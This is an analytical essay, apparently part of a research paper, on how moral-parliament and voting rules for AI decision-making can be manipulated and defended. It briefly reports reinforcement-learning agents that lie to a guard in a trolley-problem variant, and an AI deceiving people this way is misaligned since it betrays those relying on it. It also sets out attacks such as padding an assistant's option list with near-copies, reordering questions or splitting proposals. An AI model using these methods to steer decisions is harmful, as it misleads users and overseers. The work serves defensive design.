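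A machine that combines moral theories meets the other conditions better than a legislature does. Anyone who understands the theories knows their preferences, and the machine can register any preference, however slight. Honest voting protects the machine against strategic ballots, but it also removes a defence that human voters have, since they can look ahead if they know the whole agenda in advance. In the knockout that D won, such voters would see that choosing B leads to D, so they would keep C, which would win. With only A, B and C, the setter keeps this power even when voters look ahead, but the order that produces each result changes.

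A simple safeguard is to put the current state of affairs to the vote last, as British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires, so that the winner of the earlier votes must beat it directly. In the tax example, all three theories would reject 16.7% in favour of the original 11%. The safeguard depends on an honest description of the current state, which may come from the same person who sets the agenda. *Propose or Vote* (2025) explores a procedure with no single agenda setter. Each member of a group chooses either to propose or to vote, and at most two proposals go to a vote. The analysis covers options along a single line, with preferences that decline equally on both sides of each member's ideal. Majorities don't form cycles in that setting.

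### One decision or many

How questions are grouped can matter as much as their order. Suppose an AI system manages a farm and can save money for famine relief in three ways. It divides its credence equally among three theories. Each theory gives 0 points to refusing a saving and 1 point to making it, except for the one saving that violates the theory's central concern.

| | Smaller cages for hens | Unpaid overtime | Draining a wetland | All three |
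|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | −10 | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Workers' rights | 1 | −10 | 1 | −8 |
| Environmental protection | 1 | 1 | −10 | −8 |

If the system holds a separate majority vote on each saving, each passes by two to one. The result scores −8 under every theory, whereas refusing all three savings would have scored 0.

Newberry and Ord describe this danger in general terms. A theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, so a parliament that considers each decision separately can't account for some decisions mattering more to a theory than others. It may make a sequence of choices that is worse by every theory's standards than a different sequence. This becomes less likely as the parliament considers more decisions together, and a single decision covering a whole life would avoid it. But nobody could work out such a decision, since even 20 yes-or-no questions have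 more than a million combinations of answers.

In the farm case, a single decision works well if the delegates bargain as Newberry and Ord propose. Each group's favourite package contains the two savings that don't violate its central concern. If the groups can't agree, they expect a lottery among these three packages, which is worth (2 − 9 − 9)/3, or about −5.3, to each group. Refusing all the savings is better for every group than this lottery, so they all vote to refuse.

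Grouping doesn't help if the system compares packages by pairwise majority. Starting from no savings, adding the cages wins by two to one, then adding the overtime wins, and then adding the wetland wins. But no savings beats the full package unanimously, which completes a cycle, so the result depends on where the setter chooses to stop.

Under expected choiceworthiness with these scores, each saving has an expected score of (1 + 1 − 10)/3, or about −2.7, so the system refuses it whether it considers it alone or with the others. Under variance voting, the system accepts all three savings if it rescales the scores separately for each one, because this removes the information about how much each theory has at stake. It refuses all three if it averages the variance over the three decisions.

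Newberry and Ord's common-sense answer to the dilemma is to convene the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. They leave open when the parliament should convene, how to define the options and when to repeal a policy. If someone else frames the questions, each of these open choices gives that person some control.

If a system consults its theories only when the stakes reach a threshold, someone can avoid a vote by splitting a proposal into small steps. If the farm system's threshold is 1 point, someone could shrink the cages in 20 steps with 0.5 points at stake in each, and no step would trigger a vote. Repeal creates a different problem when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A is in force, successive motions can replace it with C, then B, then A again, so a person who can reopen and close the question at will can choose the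 final policy. A designer could require the system to record earlier decisions and add up the stakes of related ones, but someone still has to decide which decisions are related.

### Agents that act one step at a time

A trained agent breaks its own decisions into steps, and this can go wrong without any outsider. One example is the version of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problem with a guard, in which agents that used Q-learning often lied to the guard without going on to push the large man. Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie. Deontology objects to it, but much less than to pushing. The following scores, with five people on the track, are illustrative:

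| | Lie, then push | Lie, then don't push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Deontology | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the system learns a separate set of values for each theory, Q-learning calculates them as if that theory will choose the next move. The estimate for lying is therefore −1 under utilitarianism, where the push would follow, and −0.5 under deontology, where it wouldn't. Researchers who study multi-agent systems call this the illusion of control.

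If the machine has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in deontology, and weights their scores only by credence, lying gains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points from utilitarianism and loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from deontology, so the machine lies. At the next step, pushing gains 1.6 and loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so it doesn't push. It makes the same two choices at any credence in utilitarianism between about 11% and 50%.

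Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy, Variance-SARSA, values each move under the policy the machine actually follows. Since the machine won't push at 40% credence, the utilitarian estimate for lying falls to −5, the same as for doing nothing. The deontological objection then determines the choice, and the machine tells the truth.

Correct learning doesn't help if a person asks the machine about only the first step. Someone who wants the guard deceived could ask only about the lie and describe the rescue as certain to follow.

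A question can also cover too short a period. Kolker and colleagues note that most existing systems for ethical decisions choose the best immediate action. In their insulin case, Hal will get a delivery in two hours and has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits. He can also steal his neighbour's insulin, which might kill her. If each death scores −10, the expected score is −5 for stealing, −6 for waiting one hour, and −6 + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4 for waiting both hours. Suppose a machine also gives some credence to a theory that condemns theft, which lowers the total for stealing by 2 points to −7. The machine waits if asked only about the next hour, because −6 is better than −7, but steals if asked about both hours, because −7 is better than −8.4. Even expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale can therefore depend on how decisions are grouped, if the scores leave out what happens after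 the period in question.

### Using up a rival's votes

The order of decisions also matters under Nash voting, because each agent's budget must last for several decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that an agent might exhaust a rival's budget, though they did not test this. Suppose utilitarianism has 40% credence and deontology 60%, and votes are weighted by credence. Each agent has a budget of 1 for two decisions, and each vote uses an amount of budget equal to its size. The first decision includes an option that is catastrophic according to deontology. To be sure of blocking it, the deontological agent must match the largest vote its rival could cast, which takes two-thirds of its budget, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. If the utilitarian agent uses none of its budget on the first decision, it can win the second by 0.4 to 0.2.

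An outsider who chooses the order of the questions could get the same result by putting an outrageous proposal first and the real request second, even if neither agent has learned to scheme. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between agents might help. A designer could also refill the vote budgets before each decision, but the agents would then have no reason to save votes, and the system's decisions would no longer depend on the stakes.

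High-stakes situations can also weaken a theory under variance voting, which has no budget to exhaust, if the system keeps updating its estimate of the variance. Suppose a theory's variance is 1 in ordinary situations. If the gaps between options are ten times as wide in one situation out of ten, the average variance rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and the theory's votes in ordinary situations shrink to about 30% of their previous size. Freezing the estimate before deployment prevents this.

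### What a fixed ranking costs

A ranking is transitive if an option that ranks above a second option also ranks above everything below the second. If a designer fixes a transitive ranking before any question arrives, the highest-ranked option wins a knockout in any order, and reopening the question cannot change the result. For a single list of options, collecting the whole list and applying a rule such as ranked pairs, which considers all the majorities together, is enough. But the answer to a later question with a different list can still contradict the first answer. A fixed ranking also prevents these contradictions.

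The first cost is that the ranking must sometimes overrule a majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a related result about reward models, which score a language model's answers to match people's comparisons. A reward model can represent any transitive group preferences but none that form a cycle. With the three theories that rank A, B and C in a circle, every strict ranking contradicts at least one two-thirds majority. The theories' rankings give no reason to overrule one majority instead of another, and the Borda rule produces a three-way tie. The designer needs either scores on a common scale or an arbitrary choice, and whoever provides the scores or makes the choice gains the power that the agenda setter has lost.

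Requiring transitivity can also lead to fanaticism. Newberry and Ord call intransitivity "almost a necessary price" for avoiding fanaticism, and cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty over facts is reckless, too timid or intransitive. Suppose a rule always accepts a tenfold increase in a prize in return for multiplying the chance of winning by 0.9. After 88 such trades, a certain prize has become a chance of less than 0.01% at an astronomically larger one. If the rule is transitive, it must prefer this gamble to the certain prize. To avoid this, a rule has to refuse one of the trades, however large the increase, or give up transitivity.

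Newberry and Ord also argue that expected choiceworthiness, the main rule with a fixed ranking, is poor at selecting compromises. Suppose one theory scores three options 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them 1, 10 and 5. The third option is tolerable to both theories, while each of the others is barely acceptable to one. Delegates who bargain could agree on the third option, but expected choiceworthiness cannot select it under any credences or common scale, because its total is always below the average of the other two.

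### Order effects in groups of language models

A designer could also build a moral parliament from language models that argue and then vote. Recent experiments show that the order of speaking can affect the result. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. In one format, the models answered simultaneously and then saw each other's answers, and in the other they answered in turn. Each debate lasted up to four rounds.

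When two models debated simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% against GPT-4.1. When the models spoke in turn, both GPT-4.1 and Gemini tended to adopt verdicts that others had already given, and the speaking order strongly affected their answers. The debate format therefore influenced which model changed its verdict.

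Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found a similar effect on factual questions, where the group's answers can be checked. They grouped two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model, ran four rounds of debate, and took a majority vote on the final answers. They tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. When the stronger model spoke first, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable restored some of the influence it lost by speaking last.

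The effect doesn't always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six possible orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, early attitudes moved towards the party that spoke first, but by the closing remarks they were mostly the same in every order. The results might differ partly because these experiments measured attitudes, whereas Xu and colleagues measured the group's final answers.

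The voting rule also matters. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026), agents with different teaching roles chose how to respond to a student. Changing the voting rule changed how the group reached its decision, even with the same roles and tasks. The winner changed after deliberation in 56% to 70% of cases. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), only one model can make a final offer, and three representatives vote on it by majority rule or unanimity. Requiring unanimity would have blocked all three of the farm's savings, but it also lets a single theory block any change, which favours whoever describes the starting point.

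These experiments varied the procedure systematically, but no attacker chose the order to get a particular verdict. The agents were language models in conversation and had no credences in moral theories, so the results apply to a parliament of language models and not to an explicit rule such as variance voting. A designer of such a parliament could record every delegate's verdict before any delegate sees another's, then apply the parliament's decision rule to those verdicts. If the delegates have to debate, the designer could run the debate in several orders and flag any case where the verdict changes. Three delegates can speak in six orders, but ten can speak in 3,628,800, so the designer of a larger parliament would need to test a random sample of orders.

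## Which conditions a designer should protect first

None of the rules for combining moral theories resists every kind of manipulation. In this table, "open" means an attack can change the decision, "safe" means it can't, and "partly" means it works only under some conditions. An irrelevant option is one that neither wins nor copies another option.

| Rule | Split theory | Extra credence | Cloned option | Irrelevant option | Order or grouping | Inflated stakes | Repeated lottery |
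|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Open | Open | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| My Favourite Option | Safe | Open | Open | Open | Open | Safe | Safe |
| Borda rule | Safe | Open | Open | Open | Open | Safe | Safe |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze method | Safe | Open | Safe | Partly | Open | Safe | Safe |
| Expected choiceworthiness, fixed scale | Safe | Open | Safe | Safe | Partly | Open | Safe |
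| Variance voting | Safe | Open | Partly | Open | Partly | Safe | Safe |
| Nash voting, equal budgets | Safe | Open | Untested | Safe in one test | Open | Safe | Safe |
| Nash bargaining solution | Safe | Open | Safe | Partly | Open | Safe | Partly |
| Moral parliament | Safe | Open | Open | Open | Open | Safe | Safe |
| Random dictator | Safe | Open | Safe | Safe | Partly | Safe | Open |

Every rule can be manipulated by raising a theory's credence, because a rule that weighs theories by credence has to respond when a credence changes. The Nash bargaining solution sometimes recommends a lottery between options, so redrawing the lottery can change the decision. Most of the other gaps follow from a single theorem.

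### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list his requirements:

- The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
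- If every individual ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how individuals order those two options.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one individual's preferences always prevail, meets all four conditions. When credences are fixed, moral theories can take the place of the individuals in this result.

The standard proof uses three rankings that run in a circle. A group of theories is decisive if the overall ranking follows the group whenever its members agree. All the theories together are decisive, by the third requirement. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. One part ranks the options A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and every theory outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Both parts put B above C, so the overall ranking does too. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with the first part against everyone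 else. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, which only the second part does. Either way, the overall ranking follows one part against all the other theories on some pair of options. By the fourth requirement, it follows that part whenever the theories divide over that pair in the same way, and a further step shows that the part is decisive for every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive theory, which the overall ranking always follows.

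A rule can avoid the theorem only by dropping one of its assumptions. My Favourite Theory makes one theory the dictator for any given credences, so an attacker tries to change which theory that is, and can do so by splitting a rival theory into several versions. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and ranked pairs give up the fourth requirement, independence, so adding options can change their results. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores doesn't avoid the theorem if the theories have no common unit, which is why the theorem also applies to variance voting. Expected choiceworthiness assumes a common unit, and an attacker can inflate the stakes measured in it. Random dictator relies on chance, and an attacker can ask for another draw.

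### Unanimity before independence

Designers of voting rules usually keep the third requirement, also called unanimity or the Pareto condition, and weaken independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of Arrow's theorem for anyone who wants to avoid dictators and vetoes. Ecoffet and Lehman instead recommend breaking whichever condition is less harmful to break in the particular use.

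The usual preference for protecting the Pareto condition over independence is reasonable. If a machine chooses an option that every theory ranks below another available one, no theory can justify the choice. A violation of independence is sometimes defensible, because a new option can provide information about the old ones.

Trained systems can violate unanimity even when no one attacks them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory implies for language models, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a proof that a reward model trained on people's comparisons can score one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. The proof covers models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One set of weights has to fit every comparison, so training may get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others that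 favor different weights.

### Updating consistency and the military commander

MacAskill and colleagues give priority to updating consistency, which says that raising the credence in a theory must not make the result worse by that theory's lights. They illustrate it with Jane, a military commander who has to take aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She and the enemy have 100 soldiers each, and she has four options:

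- A: bomb a hospital to distract the enemy. This kills 10 civilians, and all the soldiers survive.
- B: bomb an ammunition factory. This kills 10 engineers, and 10 soldiers on each side die in the fighting.
- C: make no attack beforehand and travel moderately armed. On each side, 25 soldiers die.
- D: travel heavily armed. Five of her soldiers and all 100 enemy soldiers die.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
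|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: minimise deaths | 5/16 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism: ignore the deaths of enemy soldiers | 3/16 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism: the same, but killing as a means is slightly worse than letting soldiers die in battle | 3/16 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism: minimise deaths, but don't kill civilians as a means | 4/16 | B, C, D, A |
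| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism: minimise deaths, but don't kill civilians or engineers as a means | 1/16 | C, D, B, A |

No option beats all the others one-on-one. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. A's worst defeat is to D, by 11 parts to 5; B's is to A, by 11 to 5; C's is to B, by 12 to 4; and D's is to C, by 10 to 6, so D wins. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also choose D.

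Jane then hears new arguments for the last theory and raises its credence to 5/20, keeping the other credences in proportion. A now loses to D by 15 parts to 5, C loses to B by 12 to 8, and D loses to C by 14 to 6. B never loses by more than 11 to 9, so it wins under all three methods. The last theory ranks B below D, so the new arguments for it have made the result worse by its own standards.

Repeating the calculation for other credences in that theory gives a fuller picture:

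| Credence in the last theory | Simpson–Kramer, ranked pairs and Schulze | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11.8% | D | A |
| 11.8% to 16.7% | B | B |
| 16.7% to 28.6% | B | D |
| Above 28.6% | C | C |

Under the Borda rule, the result moves up the theory's ranking one step at a time, from its last choice to its first. Under the other methods, it starts at the theory's second choice, drops to its third, and then moves to its first.

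Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has this fault, so MacAskill and colleagues reject them all. Among the well-known voting rules, only scoring rules, which award points for each position in a ranking, avoid it. MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called cancellation: if credence is evenly split over every pair of options, all the options are equally good. The Borda rule is the only scoring rule that meets this condition, so their priorities lead to a rule that anyone who writes the list of options can exploit.

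Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes to options would protect the Borda rule from copies, and instead recommends the uncovered set, a majority method associated with McKelvey. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. The method keeps every option that no other covers. In Jane's case it keeps A, B and D before she changes her credences and A, C and D afterwards, so somebody still has to choose among three options and gains some control over the result.

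### Independence of clones

Researchers who apply voting theory to language models worry more about near-copies of an option. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the Indian restaurant wins with 48% when the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately and split the majority's vote. Near-copies are rare among restaurants but common among chatbot answers, so Conitzer and colleagues regard independence of clones as an important condition for chatbots.

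Halpern and colleagues explain why the problem arises without an attacker. A language model's answers to a question cluster around a few ideas, each paraphrased many times, so the number of versions of an idea partly reflects how the developer sampled the answers. Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, which turns the standard method's Borda-like ranking into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. Copies still affect this ranking, because an answer gains a win for every copy of an answer it beats.

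Several researchers have tried to repair the Borda rule. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls it "highly and implausibly sensitive" to minor variants and to options that are worse for everyone. He keeps its general form but weights the options unequally, depending on the voters' preferences. If the voters are moral theories, those weights would change whenever the credences did, so the usual argument that the Borda rule satisfies updating consistency would no longer apply. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight answers by how much they differ from the others. Halpern and colleagues note that the resulting protection against duplicates depends on the chosen measure of distance, so a designer who no longer has to detect duplicates still has to specify when two answers count as close.

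Even a rule that is provably immune to exact copies can fail badly with near-copies. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other choice of probabilities would beat it by majority on average. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never change this lottery, while arbitrarily close ones can. A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose theories with 50.1% of the credence prefer A to B. A is then certain to win. Someone adds a reworded version of A, and the rankings become these:

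| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 49.9% | Reworded A, A, B |
| 49.9% | B, reworded A, A |
| 0.2% | A, B, reworded A |

Now A narrowly beats B, B narrowly beats the reworded A, and the reworded A beats the original by 99.8% to 0.2%. When three options form a cycle like this, the lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. B therefore gets a 99.6% chance, even though the difference between the two versions of A is important only according to theories with 0.2% of the credence. The attack depends on A and B being nearly tied at the start.

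### Ranking the conditions by exposure

Each of these priorities rests on a view about what makes a rule good in general. A designer who expects interference can also ask who can reach the input that a condition protects, how much effort or money an attack would take, how far it would move the result and whether anyone would notice. The rule doesn't need to protect an input that the designer can lock, so the conditions to protect first are those that guard inputs the system needs open to do its job. These conditions differ between systems, as three hypothetical deployments show.

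### An assistant whose options come from users' text

When a user describes several plans and asks an assistant which one is right, the developer can lock the theories, the credences and the scale, but the options have to come from the user.

Under the Borda rule, an attacker can make a weaker option win by adding copies of it to the list, which can take only a few sentences. Suppose there are two options, and theories holding a share p of the credence prefer the weaker one. If every theory ranks the copies just below the original, the weaker option wins once the number of copies exceeds (1 − 2p)/p. The attack takes two copies when p is 31%, nine when p is 10%, and 99 when p is 1%. A language model can write 99 versions of a plan in moments. A careful reader would notice them, but the assistant may be the only one reading the list.

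Someone who pads their own list mostly misleads themselves. The danger is greater when the assistant's verdict influences other people, or when a third party wrote the text, such as a supplier whose brochure presents its product in nine versions.

Designers should protect independence of clones first. Under ranked pairs, adding exact copies of an option does not help a manipulator. Other added options can replace the winner with a rival only by completing a circle of majorities in which the winner's majority over the rival is the weakest. Any single ranking can agree with at most two links in a circle of three, so the three majorities add up to at most 200% and the weakest can't exceed two-thirds. One added option can therefore succeed only if the winner's majority over the rival is at most two-thirds. With two added options, the limit is three-quarters. In the judge Julia's case, theories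 with 69% of the credence rank a retrial above an acquittal, so a clerk would need at least two new options about which the theories disagree in a way that completes such a circle. Under the Borda rule, adding two trivially delayed acquittals was enough to change the result.

Ranked pairs violates updating consistency, but a user who can't change the credences can't exploit that. Like ranked pairs, expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale ignores copies, but it is more vulnerable to exaggeration. The scale fixes the unit of choiceworthiness but not the facts about a plan, so a user can raise a plan's score by claiming that it will save a million lives. Under ranked pairs, the same claim may change how a theory ranks the plans, but it can't give the theory more influence than its credence allows.

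### An agent that makes long chains of decisions

An agent that runs for weeks writes most of its own options. Outsiders can still influence which questions reach it, and when. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example that shows how much this can matter. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, whose score comes first in each cell, and common-sense morality:

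| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny applies the Nash bargaining solution to each choice separately, she should toss a fair coin both times, which gives each theory an expected score of 0. If she treats them as one choice, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. Anyone who can separate the two choices by a week can therefore lower each theory's expected score from 9 to 0. The Nash solution lacks what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call small-world consistency, which means giving structurally the same answer however finely someone divides the situation.

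Earlier answers can also settle later ones. *The Condorcet set* examines majority decisions on linked yes-or-no questions that a group takes in sequence. In some settings the possible outcomes are as unruly as in McKelvey's theorem, while in others they are regular. Suppose an agent manages medical records and a relative asks to see one. Three equally credible theories agree that disclosure is right only if the relative's need is strong and the patient would consent:

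| | Strong need | Presumed consent | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Theory 3 | No | Yes | No |

If the agent votes first on need and then on consent, each passes with two-thirds of the credence, and disclosure follows. If it votes on disclosure first, two-thirds of the credence is against it. Every recorded vote has a clear majority, so someone who reads the log may notice nothing wrong.

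For this agent, a designer should first make sure that separate and joint decisions agree. Expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale achieves this if the theories treat the issues as separable and the scores include later consequences. It is mainly vulnerable to theories with inflated stakes, but an outsider who controls only the order of events can't add a theory or change a theory's unit. The designer still has to check for theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes before locking the list. Random dictator is a poor fit for this agent because every new decision gives an unlikely theory another chance to be chosen.

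### An adviser whose credences come from a survey

A public adviser might take its credences from a survey, while its operator controls the options. Anyone who answers the survey affects the credences, so updating consistency becomes much more important.

Suppose 1,600 respondents each choose one of Jane's five theories, in the same proportions as her credences, so that 100 people choose the last theory. If another 101 people choose it, ranked pairs switches from D to B. Those 101 people would have got a result they liked better by not responding. Someone who wants the factory bombed could recruit them, and an overseer would see only growing support for a theory that ranks D above B. Under the Borda rule, extra support for a theory never has this effect.

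Respondents may also lie. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate an answer, with honest ratings of 3, 6 and 6. The first evaluator can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to their real view, by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6. Taking the median works for a single number, including the credence in one of two theories. It can fail with more theories, because if three respondents are each certain of a different theory, the median credence in every theory is zero.

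*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that protecting a system against lying can greatly reduce how well it satisfies people. In the paper's model, several labelers compare a system's outputs, and the system should maximise their average satisfaction. One dishonest labeler can make an existing method fail almost completely by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But a method that never rewards lying must, in the worst case, either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed outcomes. With k labelers, average satisfaction can then be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or a tenth with ten labelers.

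Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise method that estimates how much each labeler values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses cautiously given the uncertainty. A labeler can still gain by lying, but their bound on the gain halves when each labeler provides four times as many comparisons. The method requires that the system can vary each feature independently. Credences can't vary independently because they must add up to 1, so an adviser couldn't simply apply the method to its survey.

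Conitzer and colleagues also mention false-name-proofness, which means nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. No rule that uses only the survey totals can distinguish 101 people from one person with 101 accounts. Identity checks can tell them apart, and the operator could also compare the main result with a small survey of verified people.

### Checks that need no perfect rule

A designer can rerun a decision with small changes and flag the decision if the answer changes. In Jane's case, My Favourite Theory chooses A because utilitarianism has the highest credence. The second and third theories differ only in how they order B and C. If the designer merges them, the merged theory has 6/16 of the credence and the rule chooses D, so the decision depends on how someone divided the theories.

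Removing options gives a less useful signal. Ranked pairs chooses D from Jane's full list, but B if A is removed. The Borda rule chooses A from the full list, but D if B is removed. Nobody has tampered with the list, so both changes are false alarms. A designer would need to measure how often false alarms occur in honest cases and look for unusual increases.

Another check is to compare the results of different voting rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda rule picks C, ranked pairs picks B, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Such a disagreement shows that the choice of rule decides the case, but it is not evidence that anyone has interfered.

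Thorough checks soon take a lot of computation. A list of ten options has 1,013 sublists with at least two members. For an agent in the middle of a long task, the designer might compare each decision only with a joint decision that also covers the previous few.

An attacker who knows the checks can work around them or trigger them on purpose. If the system does nothing whenever a check fails, someone who prefers inaction only has to add an option that makes the answer unstable. Sending flagged cases to a person avoids this, but an attacker can then flood that person with cases. Rerunning the system also doesn't detect false statements about the facts.

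### The objection that the right rule comes first

A philosopher might reply that a rule should be chosen because it is right, and that resistance to attack is a separate engineering problem. An accountant doesn't change the rules of addition because some receipts are forged. MacAskill and colleagues reason similarly when they dismiss tactical voting as irrelevant to moral uncertainty. Whatever a rule gives up for security, it also gives up in every honest case. A rule that ignores stakes, for example, can't be manipulated by exaggerating them, but it also ignores real emergencies.

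The best reply distinguishes what makes a decision right from the procedure a machine should follow. If the Borda rule is correct, a retrial is the right decision for Julia, because that is the rule's result for her real options. Adding two delayed acquittals to the list of options changes the Borda result to an acquittal, but ranked pairs still gives a retrial. Someone who believes in the Borda rule therefore has a reason to let the machine use ranked pairs when other people write the list.

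The strength of this reason depends on how often each procedure goes wrong. Suppose the Borda rule gives the right answer on honest lists, ranked pairs disagrees with it on 5% of them, and attackers who pad a list always succeed against the Borda rule. Ranked pairs then makes fewer errors once attackers pad more than 5% of lists, which makes it the better choice if the errors are equally serious. Counting errors is not enough if one rule's mistakes involve much higher stakes. A designer can estimate the rate of disagreement by running both rules on honest cases, but the rate of attack is harder to estimate because successful attacks may go unnoticed.

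A philosopher can answer that the designer should keep the right rule and protect its inputs, for example by merging copies of an option before counting Borda points. Where this works, it is the better solution, because it has no downside when users are honest. It works only partly when the options come from a user's text, because the designer has to define when two options count as the same, and users can write options that fall just outside the definition.
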